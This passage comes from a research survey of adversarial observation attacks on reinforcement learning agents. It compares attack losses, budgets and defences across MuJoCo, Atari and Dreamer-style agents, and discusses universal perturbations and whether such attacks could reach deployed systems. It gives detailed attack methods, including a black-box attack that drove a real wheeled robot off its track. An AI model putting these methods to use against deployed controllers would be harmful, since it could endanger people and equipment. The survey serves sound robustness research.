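Robust Sarsa's robustness penalty usually helps, as in the Hopper test described earlier, but not always. The plain version, fitted without the penalty, reduced the Walker2d policy's return only to 2,225. On Humanoid, however, the plain version reduced the return to 716, compared with 1,036 for the penalised version. The penalty may have flattened some real slopes in the learned value function. The plain version also beat the combined attack on Humanoid, so the 884 that Zhang and colleagues list as the strongest attack result there is not the lowest return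 in their paper.

A weak attack can also hide the benefit of a defence. Zhang and colleagues' training penalty for PPO uses the same divergence as the action-difference attack. One Walker2d agent trained with this penalty had a return of 4,912 without an attack and 4,756 under the action-difference attack, a drop of 3%. The undefended agent's return also fell by 3%, so the defence made no difference on this test. Robust Sarsa, which uses a loss the defended agent had not trained against, reduced that agent's return by almost half, to 2,606. This was still nearly three times the undefended agent's return under the same attack.

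The same defence worked much better on Humanoid. The defended agent's return fell only from 6,624 to 6,074 under the combined attack, and the agent also did better than the undefended one when there was no attack. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with each method to check that this wasn't luck, and the advantage on Humanoid was consistent.

### DDPG agents

DDPG comes with a critic for Q(s, a), so here the critic attack can use the corrected loss. The additional tasks are Ant, a four-legged robot, InvertedPendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Reacher, an arm that has to reach a target. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent 11 times and reported the run with the median return under its strongest attack:

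| Task (inputs, ε) | No attack | Noise | Critic | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (111, 0.2) | 1,487 | 1,473 | 187 | 180 | 336 | 142 |
| Hopper (11, 0.075) | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,504 | 2,745 | 606 | 2,056 |
| InvertedPendulum (4, 0.3) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 |
| Reacher (11, 1.5) | −4.4 | −8.7 | −24.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 | −27.9 |
| Walker2d (17, 0.05) | 1,870 | 1,828 | 1,301 | 1,564 | 959 | 790 |

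No loss does the most damage on every task. On Ant, the agent's own critic and the action difference do more damage than Robust Sarsa. On InvertedPendulum, Robust Sarsa makes the pole fall after 92 steps, while every other attack leaves the agent with a perfect score. The plain Sarsa critic also fails on that task, so the result depends entirely on Robust Sarsa's penalty. The penalised critic does clearly more damage than the plain one on five of the eight undefended PPO and DDPG agents.

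The corrected loss therefore works well only if its critic is good. On Hopper, attacks that use the critic from the DDPG agent's training reduce the agent's return by 24%, while attacks that use a critic fitted later reduce it by 82%.

The combined attack does far worse than Robust Sarsa alone on Hopper and InvertedPendulum, although the attacker could match Robust Sarsa by putting all the weight on the critic. The weights that Zhang and colleagues tried must have put too much weight on the action difference for those tasks. Trying more values would presumably have fixed this.

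On Reacher, the attack budget ε is 1.5 standard deviations, enough to make an average joint position look unusual. Noise alone doubles the agent's penalty. Part of the loss on Reacher probably occurs because the perturbed observations lack information that any policy would need. However, defended agents scored about −12 under the strongest attacks against them, so the observations still contained some useful information.

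Training on attacked states could make an agent more vulnerable to attack. An InvertedPendulum agent that was attacked during half of its training steps still balanced the pole perfectly when undisturbed. But its return fell to 238 under the action-difference attack and to 703 under the critic attack, while neither attack affected the agent trained without attacks.

### How little the action has to change

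The convex relaxation used to train some of the defended agents also bounds how far an attack can move the action. For the defended Hopper agent, Zhang and colleagues found that an attack could vary each torque only within a band averaging 0.025 wide, about 1% of DDPG's full action range of −1 to 1. For the undefended agent the bound was 1.45, which is almost no guarantee.

The combined attack still cut the defended agent's return by 62%, from 3,128 to 1,202. The defended InvertedPendulum agent had a much wider band, 0.787, and none of the five attacks lowered its score of 1,000.

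These widths are averages over the states the agents visited, so a Hopper that is already off balance may have much wider bands. They are also upper limits, and the pole controller's actions may never have changed that much. But the contrast is large enough that the action difference is a poor guide to lost return across tasks. A cart can correct its last push with the next one, but a hopping robot has to land in the right posture every time, and small errors in the same direction can build up over several hops.

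### Whether fragility needs thousands of inputs

Pattanaik and colleagues pointed out that the early attacks on policies all targeted image inputs, and that researchers had attributed the fragility of image networks to their large number of inputs. If that were the whole explanation, an agent with 11 inputs should be fairly safe.

Policies with few inputs can also be fragile. Attacks reduce the return by three quarters on Hopper, which has 11 inputs, and by more than 90% on InvertedPendulum, which has four. However, these attacks use much larger perturbation budgets than attacks on policies with thousands of inputs, so any comparison has to account for that difference.

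The linear model behind FGSM makes the attack's effect proportional to ε·n, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' correction makes it proportional to ε·√n:

| Agent | Inputs n | ε | ε·n | ε·√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 28 | 1.5 |
| Atari, single frame | 7,056 | 1/255 | 28 | 0.33 |
| Atari, frame stack | 28,224 | 0.001 | 28 | 0.17 |

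By the ε·n rule, the Hopper attack should be about 34 times weaker than the Atari attacks, and its success would be a puzzle. By the ε·√n rule it is about as strong, and there is nothing left to explain. The larger budget makes up for the missing inputs. (An appendix gives Hopper's budget as 0.05 beside the same returns. The last column would then be 0.17, which changes little.)

This agreement is suggestive at best, because a unit of ε is a standard deviation for the robots and the full range from black to white for the games. If a joint angle usually stays within two standard deviations of its mean, a budget of 0.075 is about 1.9% of its working range, while one grey level is 0.4% of a pixel's range. By this measure the attacker of Hopper has about five times the budget per input, although the raw values of ε differ by a factor of nineteen. The tasks also differ in how much harm one wrong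 action does.

Humanoid and Hopper make a closer comparison because they share an attack budget and a training algorithm. Humanoid has 34 times as many inputs as Hopper. The best attack on Humanoid removes 86% of the return, counting the plain Sarsa result, and the best attack on Hopper removes 77%. More inputs may help the attacker, but the difference is small. To measure the effect properly, an evaluator would have to find the smallest budget that halves each agent's return.

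The number of inputs should matter more for how far an attack outperforms random noise. In the linear model with n inputs, the attack is stronger by a factor of √n, which is 168 for a frame stack but only 3.3 for Hopper. The best of ten random perturbations would reach about 45% of the maximum shift with Hopper's 11 inputs but less than 1% with a frame stack. Random search that uses a critic to choose the best perturbation, as in the naive sampling attack, is therefore a reasonable method for robots with few inputs.

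Plain noise still reduces the PPO Hopper agent's return by only 8%, while Robust Sarsa reduces it by 75%. A 3.3-fold difference in the output does not have to produce a 3.3-fold difference in the return. Noise is also drawn afresh at every step, so its effects average out over time as well as across inputs, whereas a gradient attack with a good critic can keep pushing the robot in the same direction until it falls.

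### Later tests

Li and colleagues' 2025 results for a standard Walker2d policy, given earlier, follow the same pattern. The critic-based and action-difference attacks barely reduced the return, while an attack using a specially trained critic removed most of it.

Soft actor-critic, another off-policy method, also learns Q(s, a) during training, so an attacker can use its critic. A critic that estimated worst-case value, as WocaR-RL does, would address the limitation shared by Robust Sarsa and the agent's own critic.

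### Five losses on Dreamer-style agents

Policies that control robots from camera images again have a large number of inputs. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared five white-box losses on four agents from the same family as DreamerV3. These agents have an internal memory, the latent state, which both the actor and the critic take as input. Part of the latent state carries over information from earlier frames, and part is a random sample that depends on the current frame.

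The benchmark has 20 tasks. Ten come from MetaWorld, where a simulated arm presses buttons, slides plates and closes windows, and the score is the rate of success. The other ten come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses MuJoCo and gives scores of up to 1,000. The losses are:

- **policy divergence**, the KL divergence between the action distributions for the true and perturbed frames, as in the action-difference attack;
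- **policy entropy**, which the attacker maximises to make the agent's actions more random;
- **value suppression**, which minimises the critic's value V for the perturbed frame;
- **latent drift**, the squared distance between the true and perturbed latent states;
- **dynamics consistency**, the KL divergence between the latent state inferred from the frame and the one predicted from the past.

For each combination, the researchers measured the score at a series of budgets and took the area under the curve as a share of the area for a perfect score. A value of 1 means that the agent lost nothing. They averaged one-step and ten-step attacks, with 20 runs for every result. Two of the agents, R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE, differ only in how they learn their latent states:

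| Loss | R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | InfoNCE, MetaWorld | R2-Dreamer, Control Suite | InfoNCE, Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.763 |
| Policy divergence | 0.587 | 0.519 | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| Policy entropy | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.381 | 0.304 |
| Value suppression | 0.497 | 0.427 | 0.350 | 0.313 |
| Latent drift | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.391 | 0.354 |
| Dynamics consistency | 0.651 | 0.656 | 0.421 | 0.382 |

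Across the 80 pairs of agent and task, value suppression did the most damage in 32, policy entropy in 28 and policy divergence in 12. The two losses aimed at the latent state did the most damage in four each. The differences between the losses are smaller than these counts imply. On the Control Suite, R2-Dreamer's result is 0.350 under value suppression and 0.351 under policy divergence.

Value suppression minimises V at the perturbed input. Zhang and colleagues rejected this objective in 2020, and it left the PPO walker almost unharmed. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that it succeeds here because a corrupted value misleads the agent when it evaluates imagined futures. But a Dreamer agent uses those values to train its actor, so this can't be the direct cause if the actor chooses the actions and the weights stay fixed.

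A likelier reason is that the actor and critic share most of their network. To lower the value estimate, the attacker has to change the latent state, which is also the actor's input. The PPO agents had separate policy and value networks, so a perturbation could change the output of one and barely affect the other. The critic-based attack on DreamerV3 described earlier, which did best on Pong, also fits this explanation. Training a Dreamer agent with a separate encoder for its critic would test this explanation.

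The zero-gradient problem may have weakened some of the other losses. Policy divergence and latent drift are at their minimum when the frame is unperturbed, and the benchmark's attacks start from the true frame without added noise. The random part of the latent state probably supplies enough variation to start the search, but the first step could still be poor, and half of the averaged results come from one-step attacks. Value suppression and policy entropy normally have a useful gradient from the start, but the entropy loss would be useless against the PPO agents of 2020, because the spread of their actions didn't depend on the observation.

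How often the attacker acted mattered as much as the loss it used. On four Control Suite tasks, with value suppression, R2-Dreamer scored 0.442 when the attacker perturbed every frame, 0.678 for every second frame and 0.890 for every fourth. It scored 0.678 when the attacker perturbed only the first half of an episode and 0.737 for only the second half. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the greater harm of early attacks to errors that persist in the agent's memory. A simpler explanation for some tasks is that a walker that falls in the first half starts the second half on the ground.

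These agents also show that a policy with many inputs doesn't necessarily collapse at tiny budgets. Their images measure 64×64 pixels, and the budgets in the timing experiment ran from 0 to 0.12, or about 31 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. Over that range, R2-Dreamer kept an average of 44% of the maximum score under the loss that damaged it most, although some of these tasks give credit for partial success. In Pong, by contrast, a budget of one grey level was enough to make the undefended DQN agent lose every point.

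## Perturbation directions shared across states, games and agents

A per-step attack normally computes a new perturbation for every observation. In Kos and Song's experiment on Pong, however, reusing each perturbation on the next nine frames did just as much damage. Later work tested how far such reuse can go, and its results bear on four separate claims:

- One direction of change lowers an agent's return in many states of the same game.
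- A direction found in one game works on an agent that plays another.
- A direction found on one agent works on an agent trained with a different algorithm.
- A direction found on an undefended agent works on an adversarially trained one.

Good evidence supports the claim about many states. The other three claims depend heavily on the work of one researcher, Ezgi Korkmaz, who attributes all four to "non-robust features" that agents learn from their games.

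### Non-robust features

The term comes from image classification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

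average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the attacker may add to each image:

average of [min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the label on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Suppose the average of y·f(x) is 0.3 and the attacker can shift f by 0.5 in either direction. The attack can lower the average to −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between this feature and a robust one with the same correlation on unmodified inputs.

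To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled the image with that class. The new dataset looks mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on it classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class of ordinary photographs.

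An equivalent test for policies would use actions in place of labels. The experimenter would perturb each recorded frame until a trained agent preferred a randomly chosen action, then train a new network to predict that action from the perturbed frame. If the new network played the unperturbed game much better than chance, the perturbations would have to contain patterns that predict good actions. None of the policy experiments below uses this test.

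Whether a feature counts as non-robust also depends on what the attacker may change. If an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget is large enough to move the ball in Pong, the ball's position is a non-robust feature, even though every good player relies on it.

### One direction, computed in one state

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, published at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2022, Korkmaz calls v a high-sensitivity direction if a small step along v greatly lowers the agent's return, while a step of the same length in a random direction has almost no effect. The experiments look for such directions as follows:

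1. Pick a random observation from a random episode.
2. Run a minimum-norm attack on it, which finds a short perturbation v that changes the agent's action.
3. Rescale v to the fixed ℓ2 length κ described earlier, at which random noise has no significant effect.
4. Add the result, unchanged, to every observation in a different episode.

For step 2, Korkmaz used either the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) or ENR, the variant that produces sparser perturbations. The agents were double DQNs. The settings differ in where the direction comes from:

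- In the individual-state setting, the attacker computes a new direction for every observation. This serves as the baseline.
- In the episode-independent setting, the direction comes from one state in another episode of the same game.
- In the environment-independent setting, it comes from an agent that plays a different game.
- In the algorithm-independent setting, it comes from an agent trained with a different algorithm on the same game.
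- A combined setting changes both the algorithm and the game.

The results are normalised drops, in which 1 means that the agent scored as badly as if it had taken the worst possible action in every state. Each figure is an average over ten episodes, with the ENR result first and the C&W result second:

| Game | Gaussian noise | New direction each step | One direction, same game | One direction, another game |
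|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.078 | 0.646 / 0.694 | 0.764 / 0.118 | 0.496 / 0.022 |
| RoadRunner | 0.027 | 0.821 / 0.876 | 0.961 / 0.649 | 0.816 / 0.919 |
| JamesBond | 0.038 | 0.098 / 0.038 | 0.612 / 0.019 | 0.910 / 0.304 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.054 | 0.750 / 0.646 | 0.980 / 0.956 | 0.993 / 0.036 |
| TimePilot | 0.031 | 0.815 / 0.334 | 0.517 / 0.228 | 0.312 / 0.017 |
| Pong | 0.045 | 0.995 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.946 / 0.966 |

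With ENR, a single direction did much more damage than noise in all six games, even when it came from another game. The evidence is much weaker with C&W. Directions from another game did no more damage than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, and directions from the same game clearly worked only in RoadRunner, CrazyClimber and Pong. Whether games appear to share directions therefore depends on the method used to find them. It also depends on the pair of games, since Korkmaz found that RoadRunner shared directions with other games especially often.

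In JamesBond, using one fixed ENR direction did six times as much damage as computing a new direction at every step. Korkmaz explains that the fixed direction kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles, while new directions produced a different mistake each time. A minimum-norm attack is also a weak baseline, because it switches the agent to whichever action needs the smallest perturbation, whether or not that action is harmful.

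### What the noise control leaves open

Gaussian noise has the same length as the computed perturbation but is distributed very differently across the pixels. A length of 2 spread evenly over a frame stack is a faint haze of three grey levels. The same length concentrated in a few pixels is enough to move a half-bright ball, as the earlier Pong example showed. In many Atari games, a few bright dots could look like a ball, a bullet or an enemy, whichever game the perturbation was computed on.

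The difference between the two attacks makes this a serious possibility. With a new direction at each step, ENR and C&W did similar damage, with average drops of 0.69 and 0.60 over the six games. With a direction from another game, the average drop was 0.75 for ENR and 0.38 for C&W. ENR's sparser perturbations therefore transferred between games much better.

A better control would be to scramble the pixel positions of the computed perturbation, which would preserve its length and sparsity. If the scrambled perturbation did as much damage as the original, the agents would share a sensitivity to bright dots rather than to a particular direction.

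### Shifts towards one action

Korkmaz also recorded which actions the agents switched to. The most common new action accounted for 71% of the changes in CrazyClimber, 38% in BankHeist and 35% in JamesBond. In RoadRunner, 28% of the changes went to the two actions that move the player directly left. An even spread over 18 actions would give each action about 6%. Korkmaz takes these shifts as evidence that the direction corresponds to a non-robust feature that the policy uses to choose the new action.

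A linear policy shows why this inference goes too far. Suppose the policy scores each action a by the product ⟨w_a, s⟩ of a weight vector and the observation, and takes the action with the highest score. A perturbation εv changes the score to

⟨w_a, s⟩ + ε⟨w_a, v⟩

The added term doesn't depend on s, so the perturbation favours the same action in every state. Korkmaz proves that v = w_b is a high-sensitivity direction under mild conditions. If the best action never leads by more than d, and the product of w_b with any other weight vector is at most α‖w_b‖², with α below 1, action b always wins once

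ε > d / ((1 − α)‖w_b‖²)

A random direction has little effect because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost at right angles to every weight vector.

This argument holds even if w_b does not respond to anything that predicts reward. The shift towards b would look the same even if the weights contained leftovers from their random starting values. A consistent shift therefore shows that the policy responds to a pattern, but not that the pattern is useful. The linear case also explains, without referring to the game, how one direction can work in many states, as long as the network behaves roughly linearly.

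### From undefended agents to adversarially trained ones

For the settings with a different algorithm, Korkmaz computed directions on an undefended double DQN and added them to the observations of an agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' margin penalty:

| Game of the defended agent | Gaussian noise | Direction from an undefended agent, same game | Direction from an undefended agent, another game |
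|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

The defended RoadRunner agent lost 2.3% of its range under noise, 39.7% under a direction from an undefended RoadRunner agent, and 54.6% under one from an undefended CrazyClimber agent. The Pong value of 0.659 also comes from a CrazyClimber direction.

These drops are far larger than those from noise, so the defence did not remove the sensitivity. But Korkmaz's conclusion that the two kinds of agent share the "exact same" directions is too strong, because the experiment shows only that some directions harm both. Showing that their most sensitive directions coincide would require computing directions on each agent separately and measuring the angle between them.

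The experiment also tests two of the four claims at once, because its "different algorithm" is the defended version of the same algorithm. It does not test whether a fixed direction from a DQN agent would work on a PPO agent. Huang and colleagues tested transfer between DQN, A3C and TRPO policies in 2017, but they used a new perturbation for every frame.

A further test on Pong used four variants of double DQN. A direction from an agent with a dueling network and prioritised replay, which replays surprising experiences more often, produced a drop of 1.0 in all four. Directions from another game produced drops of 0.966 to 0.995. Korkmaz concludes that differences in architecture don't matter, but the four variants have similar architectures. A dueling network changes only how the last layers compute the Q-values, and prioritised replay is not part of the network.

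### One perturbation for a whole episode

Other researchers compute a single perturbation from many observations. CopyCAT (Hussenot et al., 2020) uses a separate mask for each action. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, the attacker collects a set of observations and finds the mask that gives the target action the highest average probability over that set. To make the agent take that action later, the attacker adds the mask to whatever the agent observes.

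Tekgul and Marchal adapted a method for universal adversarial perturbations, which researchers first developed for image classifiers:

1. Record one episode, and keep the observations in which the agent's softmax probabilities differ more than average between actions.
2. Start with a perturbation r of zero and go through the observations in turn.
3. Whenever adding r fails to change the agent's action, estimate the smallest extra change that would do so, and add it to r.
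4. Limit every component of r to the budget ε.
5. Repeat until r changes 95% of the actions or the search reaches its iteration limit.

One version of r adds a different pattern to each of the four frames in the stack, and a stricter version adds the same pattern to all four. Tekgul and Marchal also tested a simpler attack that averages the loss gradients over the first observations of a recorded episode and takes one FGSM step along the average.

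The version with four patterns cut the return by more than half in all nine combinations of three games (Pong, Breakout and Freeway) and three algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), at every budget tested from 0.004 upwards. Random noise did not. At a budget of 0.01, the four-pattern version lowered an undefended DQN agent's score from 21 to −21 on Pong and from 34 to 2.1 on Freeway. The stricter version lowered the scores to −19.8 on Pong and 4.0 on Freeway, and the averaged gradient lowered them to −21 and 0.5. These results are the best evidence that one perturbation can work in many states, because they cover three algorithms and an ℓ∞ budget too small to draw a bright ball.

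Fixed patterns can also defeat defences that stop FGSM. Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from earlier ones and checks whether the predicted and observed frames give different Q-values. On Pong, at a budget of 0.01, the defended agent scored the full 21 under FGSM, but only 0.7 and 0.4 under the two universal perturbations and −21 under the averaged gradient. This may be because a fixed pattern also appears in the earlier frames that the defence predicts from.

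Zhang and colleagues' defended Pong agent withstood both FGSM and the fixed patterns at a budget of 0.01. At 0.02, the universal perturbations and the averaged gradient reduced its score to between −20.6 and −21, compared with −14.6 under FGSM. This difference suggests that FGSM was far from the strongest attack on this agent. The attacker computed the fixed patterns on the defended agent itself, so the result doesn't show that defended and undefended agents share perturbation directions.

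Not every agent has an easily found universal weakness. In Wang and colleagues' test, described earlier, adding the same pattern to every frame barely lowered DreamerV3's score on Pong. *FLARE* (2023) proposes using universal masks as fingerprints for agents. A fingerprint must distinguish copies of an agent from independently trained agents, so this use requires some directions to be specific to one agent and its copies.

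### Which explanation fits

The same results could come from fragile features that predict reward, from the network and preprocessing that most Atari agents share, or from the similar look of Atari frames. All three explanations can be partly true, and each fits some claims better than others.

Fixed perturbations also work on policies that don't read images, so Atari images can't fully explain why some directions work in many states. Tekgul and Marchal applied such perturbations to PPO policies for Walker2d and Humanoid, which read vectors of positions and speeds. The perturbations lowered the return, and on Walker2d they did more damage than FGSM at budgets of 0.12 or more. However, they needed a budget of about 0.2 to be effective. The attacks minimised the critic's value of the perturbed observation, which is a poor loss for these agents, so a better loss might work with a smaller budget.

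The similarity of frames within a game seems to help the averaged-gradient attack. Against an ImageNet classifier, it changed at most 30% of the labels, while the full universal method changed 78%. On Atari, both methods destroyed the agent's return. Tekgul and Marchal attribute this difference to Atari's predictable frames, which look similar from one episode to the next.

Reward-predicting features are a less natural explanation for transfer between games. The CrazyClimber direction hurt the defended RoadRunner agent more than the RoadRunner direction did. Korkmaz infers that the games contain correlated non-robust features. But there is no obvious reason why a pattern that predicts a good move in CrazyClimber would predict one in RoadRunner, where the agent has a different task. Common convolutional layers, common preprocessing, or a general sensitivity to small bright objects would explain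 the result at least as well.

Experiments that change one thing at a time could separate these explanations. Directions from an untrained network with the same architecture can't reflect rewards, so if they harmed trained agents, the architecture would be a likely cause. Training agents with very different networks on the same game would also test the architecture explanation. Changing a game's colours and background while keeping its rules would test the role of image statistics. Only the relabelled-frame experiment described earlier would directly test whether the patterns predict good actions.

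Transfer between agents isn't enough to show that a perturbation exploits non-robust features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) use transfer between image classifiers to separate these features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular network. They train four more copies of a classifier from different random seeds and measure how much a perturbation changes the copies' average output. On CIFAR-10, many small perturbations exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly changed features. But the copies share an architecture, so weaknesses caused by the architecture would also count as features. Crawford and colleagues warn that the method may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs, which is common in reinforcement learning.

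The theory is also disputed for images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not real features in this sense. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of features that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This explanation fits Pong well, because a few pixels at the edge of the ball or paddle are informative and easy to change.

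Li and colleagues attribute fragile policies mainly to standard training. The certified Pong agent fits this view because it can win without depending on any fragile features that may be available in the game, at least at a budget of one grey level.

### Brightness, blur and rotation

If adversarial training removed a general weakness, defended agents should also perform better under ordinary changes to the image. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested changes that require no knowledge of the policy, and undefended agents performed badly under them. Rotating the frame by 1.4 degrees produced a normalised drop of 0.997 in BankHeist, and the Pong agent lost every point under a median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its 3×3 neighbourhood.

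The study then compared undefended agents with agents trained with the margin penalty or with RADIAL, the defence from Oikarinen and colleagues:

| Game and agent | Brightness and contrast | Compression artefacts | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, undefended | 0.971 | 0.984 | 0.983 |
| BankHeist, margin penalty | 0.881 | 0.960 | 0.003 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Pong, undefended | 0.996 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
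| Pong, margin penalty | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.805 |
| Pong, RADIAL | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.901 |

Rotation, shifting and changes of perspective produced drops of at least 0.989 for every agent. Most of these results are no use for ranking the agents, because the changes ruined nearly every agent's performance. The only large difference came from blur, which ruined the undefended BankHeist agent's performance but barely affected the agent defended with the margin penalty.

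Varying the strength of each change gives a more useful comparison, and the defended agents did worse over a wide range of strengths. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness made an adversarially trained policy collapse but barely affected the undefended one. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, even an increase of 3.1 is well outside the certified budget of one grey level. An agent can therefore resist every change within that budget and still fail when the whole screen becomes slightly brighter.

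Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training protects agents against fine-grained changes but makes them more sensitive to broad ones. The brightness result fits this explanation, as does the BankHeist agent that withstood blur, since blur mainly removes fine detail. The RADIAL agent for BankHeist fits it less well, because its performance collapsed under the same blur.

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* repeats the concern that adversarially trained agents generalise less well, but it cites Korkmaz's own papers, so it isn't independent support. Li and colleagues suggest instead that enough robustness may improve generalisation. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that ordinary changes expose different fragile features from those that attacks expose. An evaluator therefore has to test each kind of change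 separately, at several strengths. The BankHeist agent whose performance barely fell under blur failed completely when the frame was rotated by 1.4 degrees.

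## Whether an attacker could do this to a deployed agent

In the experiments so far, the researchers controlled the agent, its environment and the computer that ran both. To use the per-step attack on someone else's agent, an attacker would need:

- the policy's weights;
- a way to change the policy's input at every step;
- access to that input after preprocessing, when it consists of floating-point numbers;
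- the ability to alter frames that the agent has already stored;
- enough computing speed to finish the gradient calculation within one control cycle;
- an operator who doesn't notice;
- no easier way to do the same harm.

The weights matter less than the term "white-box" suggests, and access to the input matters more.

### The weights

Some policies are free to download. Tekgul and Marchal took their PPO agents for Walker2d and Humanoid from a public repository, and anyone else can compute gradients on the same weights. But these are research agents, and if a company trains a published policy further on its own robots, the weights change. An attacker who has only the published version would then need perturbations computed on it to also work against the retrained policy. These experiments don't show how many robots in service run public weights unchanged.

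An attacker may be able to do without the weights. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked agents trained to earn a high return while keeping a separate safety cost low. The cost counts the steps at which the agent breaks a rule, such as a speed limit. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task to practise in, and uses them to train three networks:

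- a surrogate policy π̂, which learns to do the task;
- a dynamics model f, which predicts the next observation from the current one and an action;
- a danger score c, which learns to output −1 for states in the recordings and +1 for states the surrogate visits.

At each control step, the attacker runs PGD to maximise

c( f( x, π̂(x + η) ) )

and gives the real agent x + η. The dynamics model receives the true observation x because the perturbation changes what the agent does, not where it is. The corrected critic attack keeps the true state for the same reason. All the gradients come from the attacker's own networks.

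In simulation, the largest attack budgets raised a car's violations from 0.1 to 257 per 300-step episode and a drone's from 0 to 256. The experiments covered five tasks with three budgets each. The attack caused more violations than random noise in 12 of the 15 cases, and in seven of those it also caused more than two attacks that used the agent's own critics. Noise caused more violations in the other three cases.

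Fan and colleagues then attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. In the table, the safety cost is the share of a 300-step run in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track:

| Attack at a budget of 0.1 | Needs the robot's weights | Runs that left the track | Mean safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | no | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
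| Action difference, surrogate's gradient | no | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Danger score, surrogate's gradient | no | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Action difference, robot's gradient | yes | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Danger score, robot's gradient | yes | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

Knowing the weights made a large difference to the attack that only tries to change the action. It made much less difference to the danger-score attack, where the 17-point gap could be chance because there were so few runs.

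The recordings don't have to come from the target either. In simulation, Fan and colleagues repeated the attack with recordings of a different policy for the same task, and the median ratio of the resulting cost to the cost under the original attack was 1.03. Keeping the weights secret may therefore offer little protection if recordings of similar safe behaviour are public. The attacker still has to read and change the agent's input at every step.

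### Who can change the input

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) argues that an attacker usually can't modify another agent's input directly and can affect what it observes only by acting in its surroundings. For example, a trader can send orders that appear in a competitor's market data, but can't edit the competitor's view of anyone else's orders. An article on the AI research website AIhub makes the same point about self-driving cars. Other drivers can partly influence what a car's camera records, but they can't "add noise to arbitrary pixels" or make a building disappear.

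*Adversarial Policies* proposes a different attack, where the attacker controls an opponent. The researchers trained opponents against victims with fixed weights in contests between two simulated robots. The opponents won reliably after training for less than 3% as many steps as the victims. They won by moving in ways that misled the victim, not by becoming strong players, and the strategy failed when the victim couldn't observe the opponent's position.

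*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the attacker even less access. The attacker can add an agent to a shared environment, but that agent cannot participate directly in the victim's task. The paper also criticises most earlier work on adversarial opponents for assuming that attacker and victim share global observations at every step.

The criticism is convincing if the attacker is an outsider, such as another driver, but weaker if the attacker has already broken into the system that carries the observations. Fan and colleagues assume the second kind of attacker in their robot experiment. A network compresses the camera image into 128 numbers, which the policy receives along with the robot's speed and turning rate. The attacker changes all 130 numbers directly rather than trying to fool the camera, and some of the perturbed inputs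 may not correspond to any image the camera could take.

Attacks that work through a camera tend to differ from FGSM. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) cites patch attacks on visual sensors as evidence that large perturbations are practical. But a patch changes a small area a lot, while FGSM under an ℓ∞ budget changes almost every pixel slightly and computes a new pattern at each step. The success of patches is therefore little evidence that anyone could carry out the per-step attack from outside.

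An attacker might also control only some of the inputs. In the linear model, if the weights are similar in size, changing one of Hopper's 11 inputs can shift the output about an eleventh as much as changing all of them. Most experiments allow changes to every input, so they probably overstate what an attacker could do through a single compromised sensor.

### Before or after preprocessing

Storing the frame in 8 bits rounds away a perturbation with a budget of 0.001, so the attacker has to add it after that step. A perturbation with Tekgul and Marchal's budget of 0.01 would survive the rounding, but they too added theirs after preprocessing.

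An attacker who can only change the original image may still be able to use a gradient attack. Greyscale conversion and shrinking are usually weighted averages, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the original pixels. The attacker can then round the altered pixels to whole values and check that the attack still works.

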